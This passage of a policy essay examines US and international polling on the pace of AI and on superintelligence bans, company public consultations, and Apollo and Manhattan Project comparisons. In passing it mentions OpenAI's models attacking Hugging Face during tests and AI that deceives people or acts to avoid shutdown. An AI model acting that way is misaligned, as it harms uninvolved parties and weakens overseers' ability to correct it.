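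The two best surveys on the pace of AI development both used random samples. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Of these, 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In late September, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed between the surveys, even though OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in that time.

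More people want to slow AI down than stop it. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same that month.

### Superintelligence and the wording of questions

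The most detailed survey on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm questioned 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. It first defined "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

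The same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Comparing this result with the firm's earlier survey doesn't show whether opposition had grown or fallen, because the firm had changed both the question and the population.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows best how much wording matters. The institute campaigns for oversight, and it recruited its 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. But it asked the same people about a ban in different ways and published every question. Together with the other surveys, its results put support for some kind of halt anywhere from 21% to 82%:

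| What the pollster asked | Source | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |
| Which of four options should US companies follow? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% (stop until someone can evaluate safety) |
| How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 30% (never), plus 34% (only once confirmed safe) |
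| Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | Mousicos, September 2026 | 58% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Do you agree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |

A campaigner for a ban and an opponent could accurately quote the same survey, one citing the 63% and the other the 21%. Most voters apparently want protection and will accept a ban if the only alternative is to do nothing.

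The wording of the question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) complicates even that reading. The standards option would require models to include guardrails that stop AI "from evading human control", so it offered voters both more powerful AI and safety. But according to the report's summary of their case, supporters of regulation argue that keeping AI under human control is an unsolved problem. If they are right, many voters chose something that no developer can yet deliver, and a question that pointed this out would probably have won more support for the ban. However, the proposed ban was temporary, and a permanent one would probably have had less support.

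The 82% is high partly because almost nobody wants to defend building something uncontrollable. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) guards against this by asking people to rate both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support", so someone who agrees with everything ends up in the middle of the scale. The institute's three agree-or-disagree statements all pointed towards more control, and between 82% and 86% agreed with them. When it made voters choose between more and less oversight, between 62% and 78% chose the stricter side.

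Mentioning a drawback does not always lower support. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, without presenting a counterargument, and 76% of adults said yes. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and found 86% support. Slower development may not sound like a drawback to a public that already thinks AI is moving too fast. Mentioning rivalry with China did not weaken support for caution much either. Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a rapid push to stay ahead of countries like China.

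Pollsters can't assume that everyone has the same technology in mind when asked about AI. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by secondraven, examines why Ipsos found Americans nearly evenly split on AI in 2025 while Pew found far more concern than excitement. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which suggests shopping recommendations and phone apps. A repeat of one of the polls with 500 adults, followed by interviews, found that people were judging different things.

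Campaigners sometimes overstate survey results. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) says that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". In the survey, 16% were content for superhuman AI to emerge through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, which one could just as fairly call the status quo. Supporters are a small minority by either measure.

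When the institute asked voters about federal preemption, the most popular answer, with 50%, was that states should regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation". That is a rejection of the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return, but it is compatible with a law that sets strong national standards and then overrides the states. Legislators could also misread this poll as a rejection of everything the companies sought in Congress, because only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI.

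### How much voters care

On election day in November 2026, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI. These results fit the Blue Rose Research polling that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues.

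A popular policy can have little effect on elections if few voters would change their vote over it. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a congressional district and 66% of them, or 132,000, want more regulation of AI. If 2% of that group would change their vote over the issue, a representative who sides with the industry loses 2,640 votes, which matters only in a close race. But a company that cares about a single clause in a bill will remember how the representative voted.

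AI could still become a bigger issue. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expect it to, though people are not especially good at predicting what they will care about.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Pew surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025 and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. In the United States, 50% were more concerned. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% of Americans.

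Attitudes toward AI are most positive in parts of Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 36% in the Netherlands. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole.

British opinion looks more like American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. As in the American polls, that figure might have been much lower if the question had offered strict safety rules as an alternative.

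### Has the public consented?

Polls can show what people want, but not whether developers need their permission. In a 2024 Vox essay, the journalist Sigal Samuel argued that companies trying to build a technology that would transform everyone's life should get the public's agreement first. Some people in the industry have had the same worry, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who has asked how much permission developers need before they change society irrevocably. Samuel considered three objections: that people consent by using AI, that they know too little to decide, and that nobody can stop innovation.

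ChatGPT gained users faster than almost any product before it, which is some evidence that people want chatbots. Samuel objected that using today's product doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the company builds next. Many people also use AI because their employer expects it or their competitors do. The Pew survey from February 2026 supports Samuel's objection. It found that 49% of adults used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% were in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Navigator found majority support for more regulation even among the heaviest users.

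Letting people decide through their purchases works well for a product whose effects fall mainly on the buyer. Defenders of markets can argue that no inventor has ever had to hold a referendum. The makers of cars and personal computers offered them for sale, and people chose whether to buy them. This gives each person a real choice, which a vote does not, and a company that builds something nobody wants goes out of business. But the argument works badly for superintelligence, because someone who has never used a chatbot would face the same risk as a subscriber, and the subscriber could not avoid it by cancelling.

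Elected legislatures are a better answer, since they represent people who don't use AI as well as those who do. Congress could ban or license superintelligence, so its failure to do either can be seen as a democratic decision that a poll of a few thousand people has no authority to overrule. But inaction is weak evidence of consent when most voters chose their representatives based on the cost of living. It is even weaker if industry pressure explains the inaction, though the evidence for capture is not strong enough to assume that it does. Congress also cannot consent for people in Kenya or Brazil, who would live with the results of American models without a vote on them.

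Samuel has a harder time with the question of whether the public knows enough about AI than with whether using it counts as consent. She thinks people can judge what risks they are willing to run without understanding how a model works. Democracies handle most technical subjects this way, including nuclear power and monetary policy. Still, an opinion that moves from 21% to 63% when the alternative changes gives little guidance to anyone. People may have firm values but no settled view on a particular policy.

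To test whether ignorance explains the public's caution, Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they knew what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This seems to contradict the idea that people fear AI because they don't understand it, but the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so a person who already feared AI could score well by expecting the worst. Also, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group the firm listed.

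Innovation can sometimes be stopped. Dozens of countries forbid cloning a human being, and no thriving cloning industry has grown up elsewhere. AI would be harder to stop because the commercial and military rewards are far larger, so a country that stopped would worry about the ones that had not. But training a frontier model takes scarce chips and enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a biology laboratory. OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, which shows that a company can stop for a while, though not that all of them would.

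Many people expect superintelligence without wanting it. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, but 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. A company that measured only whether people resisted could easily mistake this resignation for consent.

### Votes on data centres

By CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026. They sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Among the ways the public can be heard on AI, only these votes let ordinary people make a binding decision themselves.

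The ballot results overstate how united the country is, because campaigners put measures to a vote where opposition was already strong. But opposition is also common elsewhere. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that majorities hold both views.

A local vote on a data centre decides how the town uses its land, but not what anyone trains in the building. A developer that loses in one county can build in the next and sell the same model to both. Voters also had many reasons to object that have little to do with AI safety, such as electricity bills, water and noise. Those who would welcome a data centre if the company tested its models properly have no way to say so on the ballot.

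Some of the opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre, 57% chose to ban it. When the data centre came with safety standards, transparency rules and retraining for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, even though nothing about the building's noise or water use had changed. Stricter federal rules might therefore make data centres easier to build, which gives the industry a reason to support them that it seldom mentions. If towns keep refusing data centres, hundreds of local decisions about land could together slow AI development nationally, but only as a by-product.

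### What companies have asked the public

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they want these systems or what they think of them. The first claim is fair, but the second is wrong because both companies have run consultations on how their models should behave.

| Consultation | Who took part | What they were asked | What changed |
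|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023–2024 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, which recruited their own participants | To design and test ways for the public to set rules for AI | OpenAI created a team to develop the methods further |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | To propose principles for a chatbot and vote on other people's | Anthropic trained an experimental model, and later added one principle to Claude's |
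| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | To rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain why | OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave |

OpenAI gave each of the ten teams $100,000. One team asked a sample of Americans to agree on how a chatbot should handle medical advice, and another collected the values people thought ChatGPT should draw on when advising someone on a hard personal choice. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not be binding. The programme was research into methods, so faulting it for changing little in the product would be unfair.

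Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what people told it. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to gather 1,127 proposed principles and more than 38,000 votes on them. It then turned the principles with broad support into a "constitution", a list that a model uses to judge and correct its own answers during training. The public's list overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on the company's and showed less social bias in tests.

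That is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But Anthropic never sold the public's model. In 2024 it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models, and credited the experiment for the addition. Its staff had also decided which proposals to merge, how to reword them for training and which lacked enough support.

OpenAI's 2025 survey had the most direct effect on a commercial product. The company compared people's rankings with the answers its Model Spec would favour, found that they mostly agreed, and used the disagreements to identify possible changes to the Spec. It adopted some and rejected others. For instance, some participants were willing to let models write political messages tailored to individuals, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. The refusal was probably wise, but it shows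 that the company treated the public's answers as advice.

In all three cases the company chose the question, selected the participants or the teams that recruited them, and kept the final decision. Participants could not demand an explanation for a rejected proposal or impose a penalty, so the consultations did not make either company accountable to them.

### Three separate questions

The public could answer three different questions about AI: how models should behave, what rules should bind their developers, and whether anyone should build a particular system at all. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, someone who helps write a chatbot's principles has not agreed that anyone should build a more powerful one.

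Company consultations work well for questions about how an AI model should behave. People can read two answers and say which is better, a thousand participants are enough to reveal most disagreements, and the company can reverse a mistake in the next version. The company still has the last word, but this matters less here if dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor.

Legislatures should set the rules for developers, because a company cannot credibly consult the public on how strictly the state should punish it. Polls are most useful on this subject, since large majorities in both parties favour mandatory standards under almost every wording of the question. Few people, however, have a view on whether a developer should have three days or fifteen to report an incident. Legislators can treat public support for mandatory standards as settled and consult experts on the details.

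Whether to build superintelligence is the question with the highest stakes and the least reliable answers. A mistake might be impossible to reverse, and it would also affect everyone who never uses the product. Yet the executives and boards of a few companies currently make this decision, unless a government intervenes. Polls are reason to take public opposition seriously, but they cannot settle the matter until people can respond to a specific proposal that states which systems it would forbid, what evidence of safety would lift the ban, and what would happen if other countries carried on.

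## Was the Apollo programme more democratic than the building of advanced AI?

Apollo, the US programme that first landed people on the Moon in 1969, often comes up in arguments about who should decide whether to build advanced AI. Some people describe it as a great project that a democracy chose to take on. Others see it as proof that such a project can go ahead, and turn out well, without majority support.

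Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, take the first view. If the United States starts a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person, they want it to copy Apollo and not the secret wartime project that built the atomic bomb. By their estimate, each project cost about 0.4% of national income a year, or $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian-led. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) also invokes Apollo, describing a federal project to use AI in research as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program".

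Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025) takes the second view. It quotes President Kennedy's private prediction in 1963 that "at the end of the thing they may be glad we made it". Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a November 2026 poll in which 58% of Americans said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. The Pessimists Archive article doesn't mention AI, but an AI developer could borrow its argument and answer that the Moon landing was unpopular too.

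Most Americans in the 1960s doubted that Apollo was worth the money, but their elected representatives voted on its funding in public every year and could have ended the programme by refusing it. No legislature has had to approve the building of a frontier AI model.

### What Americans thought of Apollo

*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) compiled decades of surveys and found that throughout the 1960s, most Americans did not believe Apollo was worth its cost. Between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. Only one poll, in July 1969, the month of the first landing, found a majority who thought Apollo was worth the cost, and that majority was 53%. Yet when the historian Roger Launius joined NASA in 1990, he kept hearing people say that all would be well if the agency only had the popular support they believed it had enjoyed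 in the 1960s.

Individual polls fit this pattern. The results below come from Pessimists Archive, HuffPost and The New Atlantis. The National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) gives the wording of the first two questions.

| Poll | What it asked | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 1961 | Should the country spend an estimated $40 billion, about $225 per person, to send a man to the Moon? | 33% | 58% |
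| Harris, April 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | About a third | 54% |
| Harris, July 1967 | Do you favour landing a man on the Moon? | 43% | 46% |
| Harris, April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | 56% |

Two of these questions overstated Apollo's cost, which was about $25 billion. The figure was $40 billion in one and $4 billion a year for nine years in Harris's. Harris's total of $36 billion is close to NASA's whole budget for the period, which also covered weather satellites and planetary probes.

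Mentioning any price also lowers support. The New Atlantis reports that in 1961 the space programme was about twice as popular when pollsters left out the cost. In December 2003, Gallup found 53% in favour of a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* reports that support was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". Still, it was fair to mention the price, because choosing Apollo meant paying for it. And when pollsters left it out in July 1967, they still did not find majority support.

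Launius found only one poll, from October 1965, in which more than half of the public favoured government spending to send astronauts to the Moon. The first American spacewalk, that June, may have raised support. The New Atlantis treats Harris's 1965 survey as an outlier, and even its respondents ranked space below other goals. Each time Harris named an alternative use for the $4 billion a year, between 51% and 58% preferred the alternative, including 57% for removing salt from seawater.

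People could oppose Apollo's cost without wanting the programme to stop. Launius reports that in the summer of 1965 a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it, so at most 51% can have wanted to keep it the same. Three and a half years later, 40% wanted cuts and 14% wanted an increase, which leaves at most 46%. Both limits are well below the 80% of Americans who, he writes, have favoured the status quo on space funding since 1965. People who wanted cuts were still a minority, though a large and growing one, and Launius's phrase "general acquiescence" describes this better than his 80%.

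*Polls Response to NASA*, a document in Richard Nixon's presidential library, advises treating poll approval of as little as 30% or 35% as encouraging for such a new and expensive programme. This standard is convenient for anyone defending the programme. The document also makes a sounder point, that a person who thinks a programme is "not worth the money" may still want it to continue.

Beating the Soviet Union mattered much more to politicians than to the public. In 1964, 26% of Americans wanted to "go all out" to reach the Moon first, and 66% said it was not too important. Some people supported the programme because of the rivalry. In 1967, 60% said they would oppose continuing at the current pace if the Russians were not in space, compared with 54% who said the programme was not worth its cost. But the gap is small, and only one question mentioned cost.

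### Critics and publicity

Apollo had prominent opponents. Dwight Eisenhower, who had created NASA as president, said that anybody who would spend $40 billion on a race to the Moon for prestige was "nuts". Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, had opposed human spaceflight in a report before Kennedy took office. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, thought the research money should go to problems such as cancer. Many military leaders would have preferred to spend it on missiles, according to Scientific American's *Exploring Space Can Unite the U.S.* *Public Opinion About Space Exploration* records that in 1967 Martin Luther King Jr. said there was "a striking absurdity" in committing billions to reach the Moon while spending only a fraction of that on the slums.

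Kennedy shared some of these doubts, though in public he had presented the Moon landing as a great national adventure. In November 1962 he told James Webb, who ran NASA, "I am not that interested in space." He said the programme had wrecked the budget and that only beating the Russians could justify the expense. A White House taping system recorded the conversation, but the public did not hear it for decades.

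NASA worked hard to make the programme popular. It broadcast launches live, sent educational material to schools and let *Life* magazine buy exclusive rights to the astronauts' personal stories. Chessen and Martell praise the school programmes and scholarships that came with Apollo, including a scholarship that paid for Martell's mother's mathematics degree. Launius adds that journalists and advertising agencies also promoted the programme. None of this produced lasting majority support for the spending, which is evidence that a government or an industry cannot win public consent through publicity alone.

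### How Congress controlled the money

Americans did not vote for a Moon landing in the 1960 election. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, it was unclear whether he wanted NASA to keep running large programmes of its own, according to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. A landing was among the options that spring, but Kennedy hesitated at its estimated cost of more than $20 billion.

Kennedy changed his mind after two humiliations in one week of April 1961. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* describes how Kennedy called in his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, and on 20 April sent him a memo to ask which space project offered a chance of beating the Soviets. Five weeks later he announced his choice to Congress.

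A few men made the original decision hurriedly, under pressure from a foreign crisis, and in that respect Apollo resembles decisions inside an AI company. But Kennedy then had to ask Congress for permission. In his speech *Urgent National Needs*, Kennedy (1961) requested $531 million more for the first year and estimated another $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five. He said that every citizen and member of Congress should "consider the matter carefully", according to NASA, and that a country unwilling to bear the burden should decide against it then. "You must decide yourselves," he told Congress, which approved the money that summer after little debate.

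The annual budget gave the public more control over Apollo than one quick vote could have, because the programme lasted more than a decade. Every year NASA's leaders had to explain their plans to committees of both chambers, usually in open hearings, and Congress then decided how much NASA could spend. Kennedy asked for about $5.7 billion for the 1964 financial year, and Congress approved $5.1 billion.

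NASA's funding peaked in the 1966 financial year and then fell almost as fast as it had risen (Gangale, 2026, *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond*). In that year's hearings, NASA described plans for a Moon base that was never built (Jalopnik, *Why LBJ Canceled The Apollo Moon Base*). Congress, which was also paying for the Vietnam War, would not buy more than the 15 giant Saturn V rockets already on order. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of the planned landings, two of them to free money for the Space Shuttle. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

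Public opinion was only one cause of the decline. NASA had finished developing most of its hardware by 1966, so costs would have fallen anyway. But they fell much further than that, and a large minority of the public had wanted cuts since at least 1965.

Apollo also had a powerful industry behind it. At its height, the programme employed about 400,000 people, most of them at private contractors, while NASA's budget cost each American about $27 a year. George Stigler's theory predicts that the contractors would organise to defend such a programme and that taxpayers would not bother to oppose it. Congress cut the budget anyway, but the theory may fit the current Moon programme better. In Physics Today, the historian Michael Neufeld argues that this programme will survive weak public support, partly because an established spaceflight industry has strong allies in Congress. Public funding therefore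 gives legislators control over a project, but an industry can still influence how they use it.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months while it investigated the fire and redesigned the spacecraft. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online essay, offers this pause as an example to AI developers because NASA stopped in the middle of a race with the Soviet Union. Like NASA, OpenAI made its own decision to pause, in September 2026, while worried about competitors.

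But NASA also had to answer to Congress. The Senate's space committee opened an inquiry, and the public sent many letters. Scientific American quotes one from James P. Smith of New York, who called the Moon project "the most terrible waste of national funds that I can imagine". Others urged their representatives to keep supporting it.

The hearings revealed that NASA had not been open with Congress. Senator Walter Mondale asked about an internal review, more than a year old, that had severely criticised the company building the spacecraft. NASA officials were evasive about whether the review existed. The committee concluded that the problems in the review had not caused the fire, but that NASA should have told the committee about them.

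This was public accountability in Mark Bovens's sense, because the officials had to answer to people who could cut their budget. It was imperfect, because the committee learned of the review only after three men had died, and only because a senator knew what to ask for.

### Apollo and AI compared

"Democratic" can refer to several different things, and Apollo does better on some of them than on others.

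| Question | Apollo | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The president proposed it and Congress voted for it | Company executives and boards |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Investors, customers and profitable parent companies |
| Who can stop it? | NASA, the president, or Congress by withholding money | The companies, or governments using legal powers, some of which do not exist yet |
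| What is public? | Budgets, most hearings and every launch | Mainly what companies choose to publish, plus safety plans and other disclosures that state or EU law requires |
| Who bears the risk? | Mostly astronauts and workers | Users, bystanders and possibly everyone |
| Did most people approve? | Not of the cost, except briefly in 1969 | Not of the pace, though about half of adults use chatbots |

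The clearest difference is who authorised the work. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue AGI on their own authority, because it could change everybody's life and a board of directors cannot represent everybody. They write that most debate about AI is over guardrails, when the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. They credit companies for consulting the public but distinguish "democratic inputs" from democratic control, since whoever asks for the inputs also sets the agenda. Apollo was under democratic control, though with very little public input. Nobody consulted ordinary Americans about which rocket to use, but their representatives could refuse to fund it.

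Lazar and Pascal propose a "public option", a government-backed AI programme that would work alongside the companies and serve only the public interest. This would give legislators a project to direct, as they had with Apollo, but it would not let them direct the companies. The programme would also struggle to keep pace with the companies. Large technology companies are spending up to $700 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), roughly seven times what Chessen and Martell calculate an Apollo-sized programme would cost a year. Apollo also shows that a public programme does not automatically serve the public interest as most people see it. Kennedy pursued it mainly because of the Cold War, while much of the public would rather have spent the money at home.

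The Genesis Mission has less in common with Apollo than the White House suggests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called it the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project", according to the American Institute of Physics. But the president launched it with an executive order that committed no funding. Congress still decides whether such plans get money. The Planetary Society's *The consensus problem* reports that Congress recently ignored a NASA request for $1 billion to speed up a human mission to Mars, and the plan faded.

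The source of the money also determines what happens when legislators do nothing. NASA needed a new appropriation every year, so Apollo would have stopped if Congress had failed to act, whereas privately funded AI development continues. Suppose a majority of the House opposes a project and a majority of the Senate supports it. If the project needs public money, the House can in principle refuse to pass the spending bill, though in practice the two chambers would probably compromise on a smaller sum. If the project uses private money, the House needs the Senate's agreement and the president's signature to stop it.

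Governments still have some power over AI companies. A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI. The EU can order a company to take a model off the European market, although that would not stop the company from training another one in Texas. But these powers apply to particular models or kinds of conduct, and none of them gives a legislature a regular occasion to consider whether the development of advanced AI should continue at all.

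NASA was also more open than AI companies are, though its silence about the internal review shows that public funding did not guarantee openness. Anyone with a television could see a rocket fail. Much of what goes wrong in an AI company happens on its own computers, and outsiders don't find out unless the company tells them, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Congress can summon an AI executive to a hearing, as it has with Sam Altman, but it cannot threaten to cut his company's budget as it could with NASA's.

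Some of the differences favour AI companies. Taxpayers who thought Apollo was a waste had to pay for it anyway, while people who dislike OpenAI can refuse to buy its products. Private investors also lose their own money if they are wrong. But people who don't buy AI products may still pay for them indirectly, because data centres raise demand for electricity and Fortune reports that utility bills have gone up as a result. AI companies also have to obey more governments than NASA did, since European parliaments could not have imposed safety duties on the Saturn V.

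The case for asking the public first depends mainly on risk. Apollo endangered very few outsiders, and the astronauts were volunteers who understood the danger better than almost anyone. NASA did take one risk on behalf of the whole world, because scientists could not rule out that the astronauts would bring back dangerous microbes. It quarantined the first crews for about three weeks, under rules developed with a committee that included public health and agriculture officials. The precautions were flawed, since the Apollo 11 crew opened their capsule in the Pacific Ocean before entering quarantine. There turned out to be no microbes, but nobody had asked people in other countries whether they accepted the risk.

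AI development exposes outsiders to far more risk than Apollo did. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and many researchers think that more capable models could do much greater harm. Most of the people at risk live outside the United States, so even a vote in Congress as clear as the one for Apollo would not have given them a say.

Apollo also had a fixed goal: to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before 1970. Legislators knew what they were funding and could tell when NASA had achieved it. AI companies have no agreed end point, so a legislature that approved "building AGI" in 2026 could find by 2028 that it had approved something different. Lazar and Pascal add that success could weaken public control. If AGI governed better than people did, officials would be tempted to hand it one decision after another until elections decided little. A public vote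 to build AGI would therefore be of limited use unless legislators could reconsider the decision as AI's capabilities grew, as Congress did with NASA's budget.

### Does later approval count?

Most Americans eventually came to think Apollo had been worth it. In 1979, ten years after the landing, 47% said so, and by 1989 77% did. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because another 1979 poll, which Edwards-Levy cites, found 41%. Later surveys about the space programme as a whole found smaller majorities. Gallup's *Majority of Americans Say Space Program Costs Justified* reports that 58% said in 2009 that the programme's benefits justified its costs. In 2019, 64% said so.

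In the 2009 poll, 54% of people aged 50 and over, who were old enough to remember the landing, thought the costs justified, compared with 63% of younger adults. This difference may help explain why opinion improved, since some of the approval came from people who had never had to pay for Apollo or choose between it and something else.

An AI developer who expects to be thanked later is assuming that the project will succeed. In 1965, people did not know that the Apollo astronauts would come home or that the spending would not ruin the country, and the rocket's success did not refute the objection that the money would do more good in the slums. If AI cures cancer without causing a disaster, most people will probably be glad that somebody built it, but that would not show that the developers had been entitled to take the risk, just as winning a bet does not show that a trustee was entitled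 to make it with other people's savings.

Pollsters also ask this kind of question mostly about projects that went ahead. In 1971 Congress cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner, which the White House and the aircraft industry wanted, after a public campaign against its cost and noise. Supporters could have predicted that Americans would eventually be glad of the airliner, but nobody can check that prediction because it was never built.

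## What do atomic energy and recombinant DNA show about public control of new technology?

Congress knowingly funded Apollo, but nearly all its members voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing that anyone was building one. Congress held no such vote before work began on recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms in a laboratory. The scientists who developed it halted some of their own experiments and drafted the first safety rules.

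### How Congress paid for the bomb

By the end of the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build an atomic bomb, had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Patterson (1945) explained in a War Department memo that the department used funds Congress had voted for the Army's Corps of Engineers and for speeding up war production. When it needed more, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, testified off the record.

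In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the atomic bomb project through an innocuous clause, and only eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Congress had 531 members. Senator Harry Truman, who was not among the eight, asked about the unexplained spending until the secretary of war persuaded him to stop, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

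Congress had therefore funded the project without approving it. The few members who knew about it could have objected in private, but they could not consult colleagues or voters, and nobody could judge them for their decisions.

The case for secrecy was strong during a war in which Germany might have built a bomb first, but the secrecy was never complete. Patterson noted that members of Congress had heard a good deal about the project from their constituents, and security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design while most of Congress had still not been told about the project. The habit of secrecy also outlasted the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the project as a template for Cold War programmes with hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

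### The fight over civilian control

Once the bomb was public knowledge, Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, which, according to the Nuclear Museum, would have given control to the government "and possibly the military". Scientists who broke the bill's security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

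Some of the project's leaders, including Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected. They had put up with military control during the war but wanted to exchange ideas freely again, and they went to Washington to say so. Their campaign slowed the bill, and a senator delayed it with a procedural manoeuvre, as Atomic Archive recounts. President Truman withdrew his support before the end of November 1945. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that promised to spread scientific information, according to the American Physical Society.

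Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. It transferred the programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian members.

The scientists had an interest in the outcome, since the penalties would have fallen on them. They were also almost the only people outside the government who knew enough to criticise the bill, so the public debate depended on insiders willing to speak. Civilian control brought little openness, since the 1946 Act kept atomic energy as a near-total government monopoly and stressed secrecy and weapons production.

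### An agency that promoted and regulated

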